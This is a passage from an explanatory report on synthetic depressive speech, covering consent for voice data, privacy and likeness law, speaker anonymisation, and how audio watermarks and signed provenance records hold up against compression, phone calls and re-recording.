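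Such a study would have to be much larger than Granda-Gage, which had 25 people per group. If the depressive version lowers mood by 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists call a small effect, the formula above gives 16 / 0.2², or 400 people per version. Detecting the difference between an effect of 0.2 among believers and zero among the others would take about 800 people in each of the four groups, or 3,200 in total.

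The timing of the measurements matters as much as the number of participants.

| Measure | When | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Before, just after, an hour later and the next day | Whether a low mood outlasts the recording |
| PHQ-9 | Before and at least two weeks later | Whether symptoms of depression increase |
| Sleep and missed work or classes | Daily for two weeks | Whether distress disrupts ordinary life |
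| Self-stigma and willingness to seek help | Before, just after and two weeks later, in people with depression | Whether the voice changes how patients see themselves |

Researchers have used parts of this design before. *Induction of depressed mood* (1984) measured mood before, during and at several points after a laboratory procedure that made people feel low. *Revisiting Depression Contagion as a Mediator* assessed participants' depression about two weeks before a speed-dating event, so that a disappointing evening could not affect the scores. The PHQ-9 needs the longer gap after the experiment because a score from the next day would mostly reflect the days before the experiment.

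Researchers studying how people react to hearing their own voice altered to sound depressed would need to compare the altered recording with an ordinary recording of the same person. Otherwise, they could mistake a common dislike of one's recorded voice for a reaction to sounding depressed. They would also need to report how many participants became much worse, not just the average change, and have a clinician available for anyone who did.

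No ethics committee should let researchers convince a woman that her brother is suicidal, so evidence on that kind of deception will have to come from people who have already experienced it. Researchers could interview people who received a distress call in a relative's cloned voice and compare them with people who received a text message making the same false claim. Since both groups would have feared for someone they loved, the comparison could help show whether hearing the voice adds to the harm.

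## Consent and access rules for voices, data and generators

Researchers who play people their own voices, altered to sound depressed, need their permission to alter the recordings as well as to make them. Li and colleagues write that responsible use of DepFlow requires informed consent, but they do not specify what people should consent to. Consent could cover at least five permissions.

| Permission | What the person allows | What it leaves open |
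|---|---|---|
| To be recorded | A clinic or researcher may record and keep their speech | Who else may hear it |
| To have the data shared | Other researchers may receive the recording | What they may build with it |
| To have a model trained on it | Software may learn from the recording | Whether it may speak in their voice |
| To have their voice cloned | Software may say new things in their voice | How they will come across |
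| To be presented as depressed | Software may make them sound ill | Who hears the result, and whether they know it is synthetic |

### Why one permission does not imply the next

Suppose a woman volunteers for a study of voice and mental health and talks about her weekend. In the cloning study by Polle and colleagues, software translated answers like hers into Japanese and generated them in the speaker's voice. She might find this charming, or she might feel that she had agreed to let researchers measure her voice but not to let them generate speech with it.

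DepFlow may even have used one participant's voice to speak another's words, which could include personal remarks, such as a comment about a daughter. Li and colleagues took the text for the synthetic speech from the positive and neutral sentences in the training interviews. Going by the figures given earlier, a typical depressed participant supplied about 55 of these, but the program generated 194 new utterances for each severely depressed speaker, so many must have been repeats or other people's sentences.

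Synthetic speech can also make healthy people sound ill. To test the severity control, Li and colleagues generated speech for the 47 people in the DAIC-WOZ test set at every setting up to severe. Only seven people in the whole corpus scored in the severe band, so for at least 40 of the 47, the target was a more depressed voice than their score justified. The voices resembled the speakers only loosely, and the test deceived nobody. Still, a healthy person who agrees to help with depression research may not expect software to portray her as a patient.

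Donors who have died can't be asked about new uses of their recordings. A man who gave an interview in 2012 and died in 2018 could have agreed to sharing and training, but he could hardly have foreseen a program that can imitate him from ten seconds of speech. His widow may object to a clone while his brother welcomes it, although neither of them is the donor. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking donors, when they record them, what should happen to their recordings after they die.

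DepFlow's prototypes are harder to attribute to any one person. *Mimetic AI Systems* (Bukingolts, 2025) distinguishes an imitation system's operator, target and audience, and notes that the target may be a "proxy figure" that combines traits of several people. DepFlow's severe prototype resembles such a figure, since it averages the depression embeddings of at most seven participants. No listener could recognise any of these participants in the prototype, so permission to clone their voices seems unnecessary, but they should have agreed to the use of their data in training. The person whose voice the prototype modifies has more at stake, because she will sound depressed.

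If one of the seven participants withdrew, Li and colleagues could recompute the average in seconds. But they may also have trained the encoder and the speech generator on her recordings, and removing the recordings' influence completely would mean retraining both. A consent form should therefore explain which uses a participant can stop later. This explanation is particularly important in depression research, because someone who agreed during an episode may feel differently after recovering.

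### Why a clone can carry health information

A cloned voice retains much of the depressive signal in the original, even when it reads a neutral text. Suppose a narrator with undiagnosed depression licenses her voice to an audiobook company, which uses the clone to narrate cookery books for the next five years. An insurer could run a publicly available depression detector on those audiobooks, and the result would partly reflect her mental state in the week she was recorded.

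For one narrator, that result would mean little, because the detector is so inaccurate on clones. But with thousands of licensed voices, a company could sort people into higher-risk and lower-risk groups. A narrator could not prevent this by keeping a diagnosis private, and she might not even know that she was depressed.

Sharing measurements instead of audio reduces this risk but does not remove it. *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) points out that an attacker can reconstruct speech from some common acoustic features and use some speech embeddings for voice conversion. Such features can also reveal a patient's age and sex.

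### What participants in existing studies agreed to

*The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) describes the larger collection that includes the DAIC-WOZ interviews as a resource for building an automated interviewer and identifying psychological distress. Generating new speech in the participants' voices is further from that purpose than training a depression detector, which is close to it.

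The USC Institute for Creative Technologies can give the DAIC-WOZ data only to academics and other non-profit researchers because of "consent constraints", according to its *DAIC-WOZ Database* page. Applicants must sign a form and use an academic email address. The download contains the participants' audio, from sessions averaging 16 minutes, but has data on facial features instead of the video.

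The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Extended DAIC End-User License Agreement*, which covers the larger version of the corpus, has these main terms:

- Users may do non-commercial research only.
- They may not pass the database, or any part of it, to a third party.
- They may use data as illustrations in publications if they protect the participants' identities.

The agreement does not mention cloning, speech synthesis or trained models. The *StudentSADD Dataset* (2022), from WPI, another American university, has almost the same terms on use, redistribution and publication.

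These terms suit a time when the main danger was someone copying the files. They bar a researcher from posting a participant's interview online, but the ban on redistribution does not clearly cover a synthetic sentence in that participant's voice, because it is uncertain whether the sentence is "part" of the database. The duty to protect identities gives a better argument against posting it, at least if an acquaintance could recognise the voice. A company that used a DepFlow-style model commercially might argue that it had never handled the recordings, although the model would not exist without them.

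Polle and colleagues address cloning in a footnote. They collected the English recordings through Prolific, a recruitment website for research participants, after a favourable independent ethics review in September 2024. The participants gave written consent to voice-based mental health research. The paper describes cloning as "an internal processing step" carried out with appropriate safeguards under the research provisions in Article 89 of the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's data protection law.

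This is a reasonable defence of the cloning, which served the research that people had signed up for and which the paper presents as internal to the company. But the footnote does not state whether anyone told the participants that software would speak in their voices. Article 89, in its EU form, sets safeguards for research and allows exceptions to some of the participants' rights, but it does not replace a legal basis such as consent. The defence would also be much weaker if thymia published the clones or sold them as stock voices.

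Some recordings were collected with weaker consent. Before an operator answers, callers to the Beijing Psychological Support Hotline hear an automated message that the hotline records all calls and that researchers will analyse data anonymously. *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* (Cui, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used 154 of these calls with the approval of a hospital ethics board. A caller in crisis can hang up, but that is a poor substitute for being able to refuse recording and still get help. It would be hard to argue that callers who stayed on the line had agreed to have their voices cloned.

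### The law on voices and health data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable living person. Mandal and colleagues explain that this includes recorded speech. Article 9 gives extra protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify a person. Organisations may process either kind only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or research with legal safeguards.

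Under the GDPR, an interview labelled with a PHQ-8 score is health data. It is less clear whether an unlabelled voice clone is, because its depressive traits reveal a diagnosis only to someone who looks for them, and even then unreliably. The rule on biometric data is also hard to apply to cloning, because a cloning program uses a voice to imitate a person rather than to identify one. The GDPR does not protect dead people's data in any category, although member states may pass their own rules for it.

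The US health privacy law HIPAA protects identifiable health information held by healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. It does not cover private individuals, so it would not stop a father from editing a voicemail.

Likeness laws protect people's control over imitations of their voice or appearance. Bukingolts cites Tennessee's ELVIS Act as an example of a law that requires consent from people whose voices are cloned. The Act has applied since July 2024 and covers both real and simulated voices. Article 226-8 of France's criminal code prohibits passing on a montage or AI-generated imitation of someone's words without their consent, unless it is obvious or disclosed that the recording is a montage or AI-generated. Sharing the recording with one other person is enough to commit the offence, even if it is never published.

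A federal right in the United States was still a proposal in June 2026, when the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the NO FAKES Act (Donaldson, 2026). The version introduced in May would let every individual control realistic digital replicas of their voice (U.S. Senate, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, 2026). The committee replaced that text with an amended one, so the details may have changed. Platforms would also be liable for hosting a replica they knew was unauthorised, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, published by Senator Blackburn's office.

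The May version is a useful model for consent forms. A licence to use a living adult's voice would be valid only if it was signed and described the intended uses in reasonable detail, and it would be valid for at most ten years. A narrator who had licensed her voice for "audiobooks" could then object if her clone played a suicidal patient in an advertisement. After her death, her heirs would hold the right to her voice for ten years, and longer only if they could show that it was still in public use. Few research participants have voices in public use, so for most of them protection would end ten years after death.

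The bill would restrict research and general-purpose software less. It exempts accredited non-profit educational institutions that act without seeking commercial advantage. It covers a generator only if the maker designed or marketed it mainly to copy specific people without permission, or if it has little other commercial use. DepFlow would probably fall outside the bill on both grounds, and an averaged prototype is not "readily identifiable" as anyone.

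#### True words in a false tone

Most likeness laws clearly target fakes in which someone appears to say something they never said. The slowed voicemail in the custody dispute is different because the mother did say those words.

| Rule | In force | Whether it would cover the slowed voicemail |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | Possibly, unless the father's use counts as purely personal |
| French criminal code, Article 226-8 | Yes | Possibly, if slowing the message makes it a montage |
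| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Yes | Doubtful, because he did not make it available to the public |
| NO FAKES Act, May version | No, a bill in June 2026 | Doubtful, for the same reason |

The NO FAKES Act comes closest to describing the edit. Its definition of a replica includes a real recording if someone has materially altered its "fundamental character". A message slowed until a busy woman sounded barely able to speak might qualify, though her lawyer would also have to show that it was a "newly created" representation. But the bill imposes liability for making replicas public, so she would have a much better case if the father had posted the recording on social media instead of giving it to a judge.

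Under the GDPR, it may not matter that the implied diagnosis is false. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. The mother could therefore argue that a recording altered to suggest depression reveals health information about her, even though she is well. The father could invoke the exception for legal claims, but a falsified recording is hard to defend as necessary. No court appears to have decided a case about an altered tone of voice.

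The ordinary rules against giving false evidence would probably help her more than any of these laws. They don't depend on whether the recording is a replica, a montage or health data, though she would still have to prove that it was edited.

### Controls on data, models and cloning services

Access rules for a dataset give its owner a record of who received it and grounds to act against misuse. The owner still cannot see what happens to the data on a researcher's computer, and one leaked interview would be enough to clone the speaker's voice.

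A trained model can also leak information. Mandal and colleagues describe *membership inference*, in which an attacker tests whether a model's training data included a particular person. Small datasets are especially vulnerable because models tend to memorise unusual examples. Most DAIC-WOZ participants were not depressed, so showing that a man took part would not reveal a diagnosis. Showing that he contributed to the severe prototype would reveal much more, because only one man in the corpus scored that high.

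Mandal and colleagues conclude that such risks prevent the release of model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, but companies and researchers still release them. Anyone can download Kintsugi's depression detector and the eight cloning models that Polle and colleagues tested, and nobody can recall the copies. A developer can instead keep a model on its own computers and let approved users send it requests. The developer can then record how people use the model and withdraw access, but outside researchers find it harder to check claims about the model.

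For DepFlow, this restriction would protect the people in the training data more than potential victims of fabrication, because someone can already make a voicemail sound gloomy with ordinary audio software. Participants who scored as severely depressed would have little protection if a public model had memorised their voices.

#### Consent checks by cloning companies

A company that sells voice cloning can ask its customers for proof of consent. In the weakest check, the customer ticks a box confirming that they have the right to use the voice. In a stronger check, the company has the speaker read a randomly chosen sentence aloud and compares that recording with the sample submitted for cloning.

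The American organisation Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning services in early 2025. Four had no technical means of confirming that the speaker had consented, and relied on the customer's word. That is poor protection against someone who plans to deceive people with the cloned voice, because they would be willing to lie about consent too. The services may have improved since then.

A spoken check also has limits, because a deceiver could clone the voice with an open model and have the clone read the random sentence. The forensic tests described earlier show that a clone can match the real speaker well, so the service would need to detect synthetic speech too. Even a perfect check would confirm only that the speaker allowed cloning. A woman might clone her voice to record bedtime stories for her son, and her husband could later use the same account to generate a despairing message.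 To protect her, the service would have to ask how the voice will be used as well as whose it is, or at least notify her when someone generates speech with it.

### Removing the speaker from the recording

Researchers could share recordings with less risk if they could remove a speaker's identity but keep the signs of illness. This is difficult because the two overlap in the voice. Cui and colleagues compared five ways of disguising the voice. The table gives the equal error rate of a program that tries to match disguised recordings to real speakers, so a higher rate means a better disguise.

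| Method | What it changes | Equal error rate | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch shifting | Moves the pitch by three semitones | Generally above 40% | More errors in automatic transcripts |
| Spectral formant scaling | Stretches the pattern of frequencies | Lowest of the five | Weak disguise |
| Formant shifting by linear prediction | Moves the resonances of the throat and mouth | 35% in one test on Italian reading | Lower sound quality |
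| Voice conversion | Puts the speech into another person's voice | 43–51% | Loses much of the pitch pattern |
| Transcription and resynthesis | Has another synthetic voice read the transcript | 34–54% | Discards the original rhythm and tone |

Resynthesis made it significantly harder to detect depression in people reading a fable aloud, because everyone read the same words and only the delivery could differ. But no method suited every illness, so Cui and colleagues built CASA, a program in which a language model chooses a method, tests the result and tries again, up to seven times. CASA can also mask names, addresses and telephone numbers.

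CASA was tested on 14 tasks in five languages, including three tasks concerned with depression. To pass, the disguised speech had to give an equal error rate of at least 20%, and a classifier's accuracy in detecting the illness had to fall by less than three percentage points. Where recordings contained private details, the program also had to locate them with an F1 score of at least 0.75. CASA passed on all 14 tasks. The best single method passed on 8, and an existing system that hides both voice and content passed on 4.

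CASA's perfect score is less impressive because the system could retry until it passed and chose its settings using the same kind of measurements that determined success. Some tests were also small. One of the two depression collections had 52 speakers, so three percentage points is fewer than two people. The main finding, that the best disguise depends on the illness and the task, is more reliable.

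Attacks that were not used to choose the settings are a fairer test of privacy. A program trained on disguised speech had an average equal error rate of 33.8%, and a speech language model was wrong 44.1% of the time when judging whether two recordings came from the same person.

Suppose an attacker has a recording of one patient and searches for her among 1,000 disguised speakers. At an error rate of 33.8%, the program has a 66% chance of flagging her but also flags about 338 others, so she is fairly well hidden. At the pass mark of 20%, it has an 80% chance of flagging her and also flags about 200 others. The protection is weaker against someone who already suspects that a particular recording is hers. If he starts at 50%, a match raises his estimate to 66% at the first error rate and 80% at the second, which is far from anonymity in the ordinary sense.

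Private details in what callers say are a separate risk. In the hotline calls, which last almost 40 minutes on average, CASA located sensitive passages with an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.57 for the older system. Even with CASA, a surname can remain in the recording, and that may be enough to identify the caller. Cui and colleagues recommend human review where any remaining leak would be unacceptable.

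Clinicians gave the disguised recordings average scores above 4 out of 5 for whether they were acceptable to share with outside researchers under a data-use agreement. They were not asked about publication. In recordings from adolescents, some of them at risk of suicide, one expert rated the preservation of meaning at 4.78 but gave only 3.56 for the preservation of acoustic information, which researchers need to study how depression sounds.

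The method also shifts part of the consent problem to the people whose voices it borrows. For voice conversion, CASA uses voices from AISHELL-1, a Mandarin speech recognition corpus, so someone who read sentences aloud for that corpus could be heard describing thoughts of suicide on a hotline. The speakers agreed to be recorded, but probably never considered being presented as people in crisis. Wholly synthetic target voices that don't resemble any real person would avoid this.

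Anonymisation does not prevent fabrication either. It deliberately keeps the signs of illness, so anonymised recordings would be good material for a generator of invented patients.

### Whether strict consent makes the data less representative

The main objection to asking for so many permissions is that it could leave researchers with fewer and less varied voices. DAIC-WOZ, for example, could lose its only severely depressed man if he refused. Mandal and colleagues argue that privacy concerns keep mental health datasets small, and that small datasets produce biased models. In *Using voice and speech data in healthcare*, Malo, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues (2026) reviewed 65 articles and found complaints that privacy rules stifle innovation, as well as concerns about bias and missing groups.

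Mandal and colleagues report that many patients are reluctant to have their therapy recorded because they lack adequate guarantees about the data and the models. Patients with more to lose from exposure, such as a pilot or a parent in a custody dispute, may be the most likely to refuse. Stricter guarantees could persuade some of them to agree.

Separate permissions can also preserve data that an all-or-nothing form would lose. Suppose 80 of 100 patients would let researchers train a detector on their speech, and 50 of those 80 would also allow cloning. If the form requires consent to both uses, researchers get 50 participants. If it has a separate box for each use, they get 80 for the detector and 50 for the generator. With a vague form that mentions only "research", they might get 80 for both, but 30 of those people would then have their voices cloned against their wishes.

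Organisations can obtain written consent even for large voice collections. Thymia obtained it from more than 30,000 English speakers, although about 70% were White and 60% were women, so the group was not representative despite its size. Anonymisation may also help widen access. Cui and colleagues disguised the voices of 1,223 adolescents in a study of suicide risk, then shared the recordings with a second institution.

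Researchers can train a detector on disguised speech or on recordings from people who refuse cloning, but a generator that imitates real patients needs recordings from people who agree to be cloned. If men, older people or the most severely ill refuse more often, the generator's voices will represent them badly. Researchers could at least count refusals by age, sex and severity and publish the figures with the model, so that a teacher choosing synthetic patients would know which groups were underrepresented.

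## Watermarks and provenance records

Consent forms and access rules bind the people who make synthetic speech, but they do little to help someone who receives a worrying voicemail find out where it came from. Li and colleagues suggest watermarking or provenance tracking for this purpose. Companies that generate speech can also keep logs of their output and add audible or written labels.

| Tool | What finding it proves | What its absence proves |
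|---|---|---|
| Hidden watermark: a signal in the sound that a matching detector can read | Some of the audio probably passed through software that adds this mark | Very little, because many generators add no mark and later processing can destroy one |
| Signed provenance record: information attached to the file with a digital signature | The holder of a particular key signed these statements about this exact file | Nothing, because most genuine recordings have no record either |
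| Provider's log: a company's list of the audio it generated | One of its accounts generated matching audio at a certain time | Only that this company has no match, perhaps because it deleted old entries |
| Audible or written label, such as "AI-generated" | Someone described the recording as synthetic | Nothing, because anyone can cut a label off |

Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence than not finding one. Let m be the share of fakes with a readable mark, and f the share of genuine recordings in which the detector wrongly finds one. Finding a mark multiplies the odds that a recording is fake by m / f, and finding none multiplies them by (1 − m) / (1 − f). Suppose 30% of fakes have a readable mark and the detector wrongly finds one in 1 of every 1,000 genuine recordings. A judge who initially thinks a recording is 50% likely to be fake should raise that estimate to 99.7% if the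 detector finds a mark, but lower it only to 41% if it does not. The value of m for fake voicemails is unknown, and the calculation assumes that nobody has added a mark to genuine speech.

### How AudioSeal hides and finds a mark

Chen and colleagues divide watermarks into those that software adds to finished speech and those that developers build into the speech generator by training it together with a detector. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) introduced AudioSeal, which can mark the output of any generator because it works on finished speech.

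AudioSeal consists of an embedding network and a detector, trained together on one-second clips of 16,000 numbers, called samples. The embedding network takes the speech s and produces a faint signal δ of the same length. The marked speech is s + δ.

The training program then damages the marked clip. It picks five stretches of a tenth of a second each, and in each one it restores the unmarked speech (with a probability of 40%), inserts silence (20%), inserts another recording (20%) or changes nothing (20%). This teaches the detector to find where a mark starts and stops. Next, the program applies an edit, such as a filter, noise, an echo, a change of speed or MP3 compression. It more often chooses the edits that the detector handles worst.

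The detector estimates the probability D that each sample is marked. The training penalty is −ln D for a marked sample and −ln(1 − D) for an unmarked one, averaged over the clip. The penalty for a marked sample is 0.11 if D is 0.9, but 2.30 if D is 0.1.

This penalty alone would produce a loud, obvious mark. Other penalties therefore keep δ small, keep the spectrum close to the original, and punish differences that a further network can spot. The heaviest of them makes use of *auditory masking*, the ear's failure to notice a faint sound beneath a louder one at the same moment and in the same frequency range. The program divides the speech and the mark into small tiles of time and frequency, and calculates for each tile

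l = loudness of δ − loudness of s.

By far the most weight goes to the tiles where l, the loudness of the mark relative to the speech, is highest. If the mark is 10 dB quieter than the speech in one tile and 30 dB quieter in another, nearly all the weight falls on the first tile, where a listener is more likely to hear the mark.

Quiet speech can hide only a quiet watermark, and a long pause can hide almost none, which could be a weakness with depressive voices. A slow, soft message probably contains less of the watermark than a lively one of the same length, and background noise could drown it out sooner, though no one has published a test of this.

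#### Finding part of a recording

To judge a whole recording, AudioSeal averages D over all the samples and flags the recording if the average exceeds 0.5. This can miss a recording that is only partly synthetic. If a 40-second voicemail contains one 10-second synthetic sentence, the average is only about 0.25, even if the detector works perfectly. An examiner should therefore look at the estimates for each moment, which would show 10 seconds of marked speech.

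San Roman and colleagues tested this with 10-second clips in which one second was marked. They measured the overlap between the marked and flagged stretches, where 1 is a perfect match. In the main text of the paper, AudioSeal scores 0.99 and WavMark, an older watermark from Microsoft, scores 0.35. In an appendix table, AudioSeal scores only 0.80 on what the table describes as the same test. Either AudioSeal score would be good enough to direct an examiner to the right sentence.

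AudioSeal can also hide a 16-bit message that identifies the customer or the version of the generator. When San Roman and colleagues simulated 10,000 versions and edited the recordings, the detector identified the right version for only 56% of clips. It attributed about 12% of the clips in which it found a mark to the wrong version. A company using such messages to identify customers would need to check the result against its log before accusing anyone.

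#### False positives

AudioSeal made no errors on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked clips, all unedited. Across 15 test conditions, most of them harsher than in training, it found 98% of the marks on average and wrongly flagged 4% of unmarked clips. One harsh filter that removed low frequencies raised the false-positive rate to 60%. The averages somewhat overstate AudioSeal's accuracy, because San Roman and colleagues chose the best threshold for each edit after they knew which clips were marked.

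A laboratory has to measure a watermark detector's false-positive rate on real recordings, because the bits that the detector reads from unmarked speech may not be random. If they were as random as coin tosses, a given 16-bit message would match by chance in one of every 65,536 recordings on average. But when San Roman and colleagues ran WavMark's detector on genuine speech, it read 0 more often than 1, so messages with many zeros matched too often.

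### How a signed record works

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Software that follows the standard creates a record in four steps:

1. It lists statements about the file, for example that an AI model generated the audio on a certain date.
2. It calculates a *hash* of the audio, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters even one sample.
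3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key that only the signer should have.
4. It attaches the signature and a certificate that identifies the signer, usually inside the file.

To check the record, another program confirms that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts and uses the signer's public key to verify the signature. It then recalculates the hash of the audio. If the result differs from the signed hash, the audio has changed since it was signed. Editing software that follows the standard can add a new signed record that describes the edit and refers to the old one, so a file can build up a history of its edits.

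A valid signature on a provenance record shows who made its statements, but not that they are true. A dishonest company could sign a record that describes a synthetic patient's speech as a genuine recording. The record is also easy to lose, because many programs and websites discard attached information when they convert a file. The standard therefore lets a watermark in the sound hold an identifier that a program can use to look up a stored copy of the record.

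A provenance record for synthetic depressive speech could include the severity setting and a note of the speaker's consent. A researcher who later found the file would then know that the depressive symptoms were synthetic. But if the record also named the speaker, it could spread the health information that the consent rules are meant to protect.

### From the generator to the courtroom

Suppose the father in the custody dispute uses a commercial service to clone the mother's voice and generates a message in which she says she cannot get out of bed. The service uses all four tools. He converts the file to MP3, cuts off the spoken label, and plays the rest over the phone to the grandmother's voicemail. The grandmother records the voicemail by holding a second phone to the speaker, then gives the copy to the court.

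| Stage | Watermark | Signed record | Provider's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Present | Valid | Complete |
| Conversion to MP3 and trimming | Usually survives | Lost or invalid, unless the software signs the changes | Unaffected |
| Phone call | Depends on the watermark and the network | Gone, because a call transmits only sound | Unaffected, but harder to match |
| Re-recording | Often unreadable, especially from a distance | Any new record describes only the copy | Unaffected, but harder still to match |
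| Courtroom | Useful if an expert has the right detector | Available only if someone kept the original file | Useful if the company still has it and discloses it |

The signed record could even mislead the court after the re-recording. If the grandmother's second phone signs what it records, the copy will have a valid record from a real device with the correct date. That record shows that a phone picked up the sound in her kitchen, but not that the mother ever spoke the words.

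The log lasts longest because it never leaves the company's computers. The copy's hash no longer matches the original's, so the company would have to search the log by the words spoken or by a rougher comparison of the sound. A match would point to the father's account, though he could say someone else had used it.

#### Compression and neural codecs

Neural codecs, which rebuild speech from compact codes, are a serious problem for good watermarks, though ordinary compression is now a minor one. A watermark is meant to be inaudible, so a codec that keeps only what it needs to rebuild the speech tends to discard it. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) attributes the damage to the codec's cycle of analysis, coding and regeneration.

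In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, Juvela (2026) compared AudioSeal and WavMark with a new watermark trained to survive two neural codecs, Mimi and SNAC. The table shows the percentage of marked recordings each detector found while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones, so random guessing would score 1%.

| What happened to the marked speech | AudioSeal | WavMark | Juvela's watermark |
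|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |
| MP3 at 32 kbps | 100% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Opus at 32 kbps, a common codec for internet calls | 100% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Simulated room echo | 81.7% | 100% | 25.4% |
| EnCodec at 6 kbps | 62.7% | 0.5% | 97.9% |
| DAC at 8 kbps | 100% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.2% | 2.2% | 62.6% |
| Mimi | 1.3% | 0.2% | 83.6% |
| SNAC | 1.0% | 1.1% | 80.0% |
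| NanoCodec | 0.9% | 0.4% | 77.2% |

The last four rows show that AudioSeal and WavMark became almost useless after some neural codecs, although listeners would still hear the same message. Juvela's watermark did much better, partly because its training included Mimi and SNAC. Its training did not include SpeechTokenizer or NanoCodec, so the results for those two codecs are the fairer test. But an echo or MP3 compression damaged Juvela's watermark more than it damaged AudioSeal and WavMark, and three neural codecs in a row reduced detection to 21.9%.

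Results for the same watermark can vary greatly between studies. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) also tested WavMark on audio that had passed through DAC and detected none of the marks, where Juvela had detected 99.4%. The studies used different DAC settings. Juvela also assumed that the start of each one-second mark was known and averaged the detector's readings over the whole recording, which makes detection easier. *Latent Audio Watermarking* detected between 55% and 91% of AudioSeal marks, depending on how much detail DAC kept. A court should therefore ask which watermark a laboratory looked for and how it tested its detector.

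Several groups are trying to put marks into the parts of a speech signal that a codec has to preserve. *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) shapes its mark like speech, so the mark can be stronger without becoming audible. *NeuMark* (2026) puts its mark into a codec's internal codes. Its mark survived neural codecs better than those of AudioSeal and WavMark. Changes in speed remained difficult for every method in that comparison, and someone might slow a voice to make it sound more depressed.

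#### Phone calls

A watermark can survive the narrow frequency range of a traditional phone line. In Juvela's tests, the detectors for AudioSeal and WavMark found every watermark after a filter removed everything above 4,000 Hz.

*Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (2026) shows how much a watermark's reliability depends on the frequencies it uses. In tests on 72 clips of telephone-quality speech, the watermarking program verified 94% of the clips with a setting for high-quality audio, which uses about 2,150 to 7,320 Hz, but only 72% after one type of compression. With a lower band, about 350 to 3,620 Hz, it verified every clip under every test condition. However, the clips were already telephone quality when they were marked, so the test was easier than sending a marked studio recording through a phone network.

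*Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) tested whether a watermark against phone scams could still be detected after marked speech passed through the codecs of internet calls. With G.711, the standard codec of traditional telephony, the detector flagged 98% of marked recordings but also 19% of unmarked ones. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds that a recording is marked by about 5, which should raise a judge's estimate from 50% to 84%. At one setting of 48 kbps, the detector flagged 8% of marked recordings and 50% of unmarked ones, so relying on a positive result would wrongly incriminate genuine callers.

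Genuine callers could also mark their own speech. *CallShield* (2026) hides a 16-bit message in live speech to authenticate the caller, and most of the bits survived simulated telephone faults. A grandmother could then be suspicious of a call that lacked her daughter's mark. Such a system would protect only families who had set it up beforehand, and a real call from the daughter on a borrowed phone would lack the mark and seem fake.

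#### Re-recording

A watermark is probably most likely to fail when the grandmother holds one phone to another. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of nine audio watermarks, played marked recordings through a laptop's speaker and re-recorded them with its microphone. At half a metre, the messages from WavMark and Timbre were still mostly correct, while the bits from the other seven were close to random. At 2.5 and 5 metres, most of the nine had fewer than 60% of their bits correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

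The test used only five recordings per watermark, so the ranking is uncertain. It also measured whether the hidden message survived, which is harder than detecting the mark's presence. This difference may explain why AudioSeal did badly after time-stretching in *SoK*, while San Roman and colleagues still detected 99% of its marks in speech played 1.25 times as fast. An expert might therefore be able to tell the court that the grandmother's copy contains synthetic speech, but not which customer generated it.

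#### Deliberate removal

Watermarks can be damaged by accident, but someone who wants to remove one can also try many kinds of processing and keep whichever version still sounds good. None of the nine watermarks tested in *SoK* survived all 22 kinds of distortion, and some of the successful attacks needed no knowledge of how the watermark worked.

San Roman and colleagues found that attackers could remove watermarks far more effectively when they had access to the detector, and they recommend keeping it secret. But a grandmother, a newspaper or an opposing expert can check a recording only if they can use a detector. A company could offer checks through a website without releasing the software, but everyone would then have to trust the company's answer.

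### Speech that never gets a mark

A commercial service can mark everything it produces because the software runs on its own computers. With an open-weight generator, the user controls the software and can switch the marking off. For *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) generated speech with six open text-to-speech systems and disabled the built-in watermarks. They did this for legitimate research, but someone intending to deceive could do the same. Developers can make this harder by training the mark into the generator, although a user could still process the audio to remove the mark or choose another generator.

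AI companies can't mark or log speech that no generator produced, such as a real voicemail that the father slows down with ordinary audio software. If the phone system had signed the original message, the signed record could help reveal the change because the slowed version would no longer match the hash, but voicemail normally arrives unsigned.

No depressive-speech generator is known to use a watermark or a signed record. Li and colleagues recommend considering both, but describe neither as part of DepFlow. DepressGEN used ChatTTS, whose developers say in their public documentation that they added a little high-frequency noise and reduced the sound quality to discourage misuse. That noise is the closest thing to a watermark in DepressGEN, but the system's muffling step probably removed most of it. The speech of the simulated patients that use ElevenLabs may be watermarked, because Müller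 and Debus list the company among those that use watermarks.

Processing time is not much of an obstacle to watermarking. AudioSeal took an average of about 7 milliseconds to mark a clip of up to 10 seconds, so it could mark DepFlow's 1,358 extra utterances from severely depressed speakers in about ten seconds.

### When a mark misleads a detector

Watermarks in training data can make a deepfake detector unreliable. Müller and Debus trained a detector on unmarked genuine recordings and synthetic ones marked with PerTh, a watermark from Resemble AI, where Müller also works. The detector learned to rely on the watermark. Its equal error rate was 0.7% on marked fakes but 31.2% on unmarked ones. When Müller and Debus added the watermark to genuine speech, the detector labeled 58% of those recordings fake, compared with 0.3% for a detector trained without watermarks.

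A commercial detector had a milder form of the problem. It wrongly flagged 4 of 100 genuine English recordings, and 13 of the same 100 after Müller and Debus added the PerTh watermark. Someone could exploit this to discredit real evidence. For example, an employer could add a watermark to a distressed worker's genuine voicemail and then claim to have found that it was synthetic.

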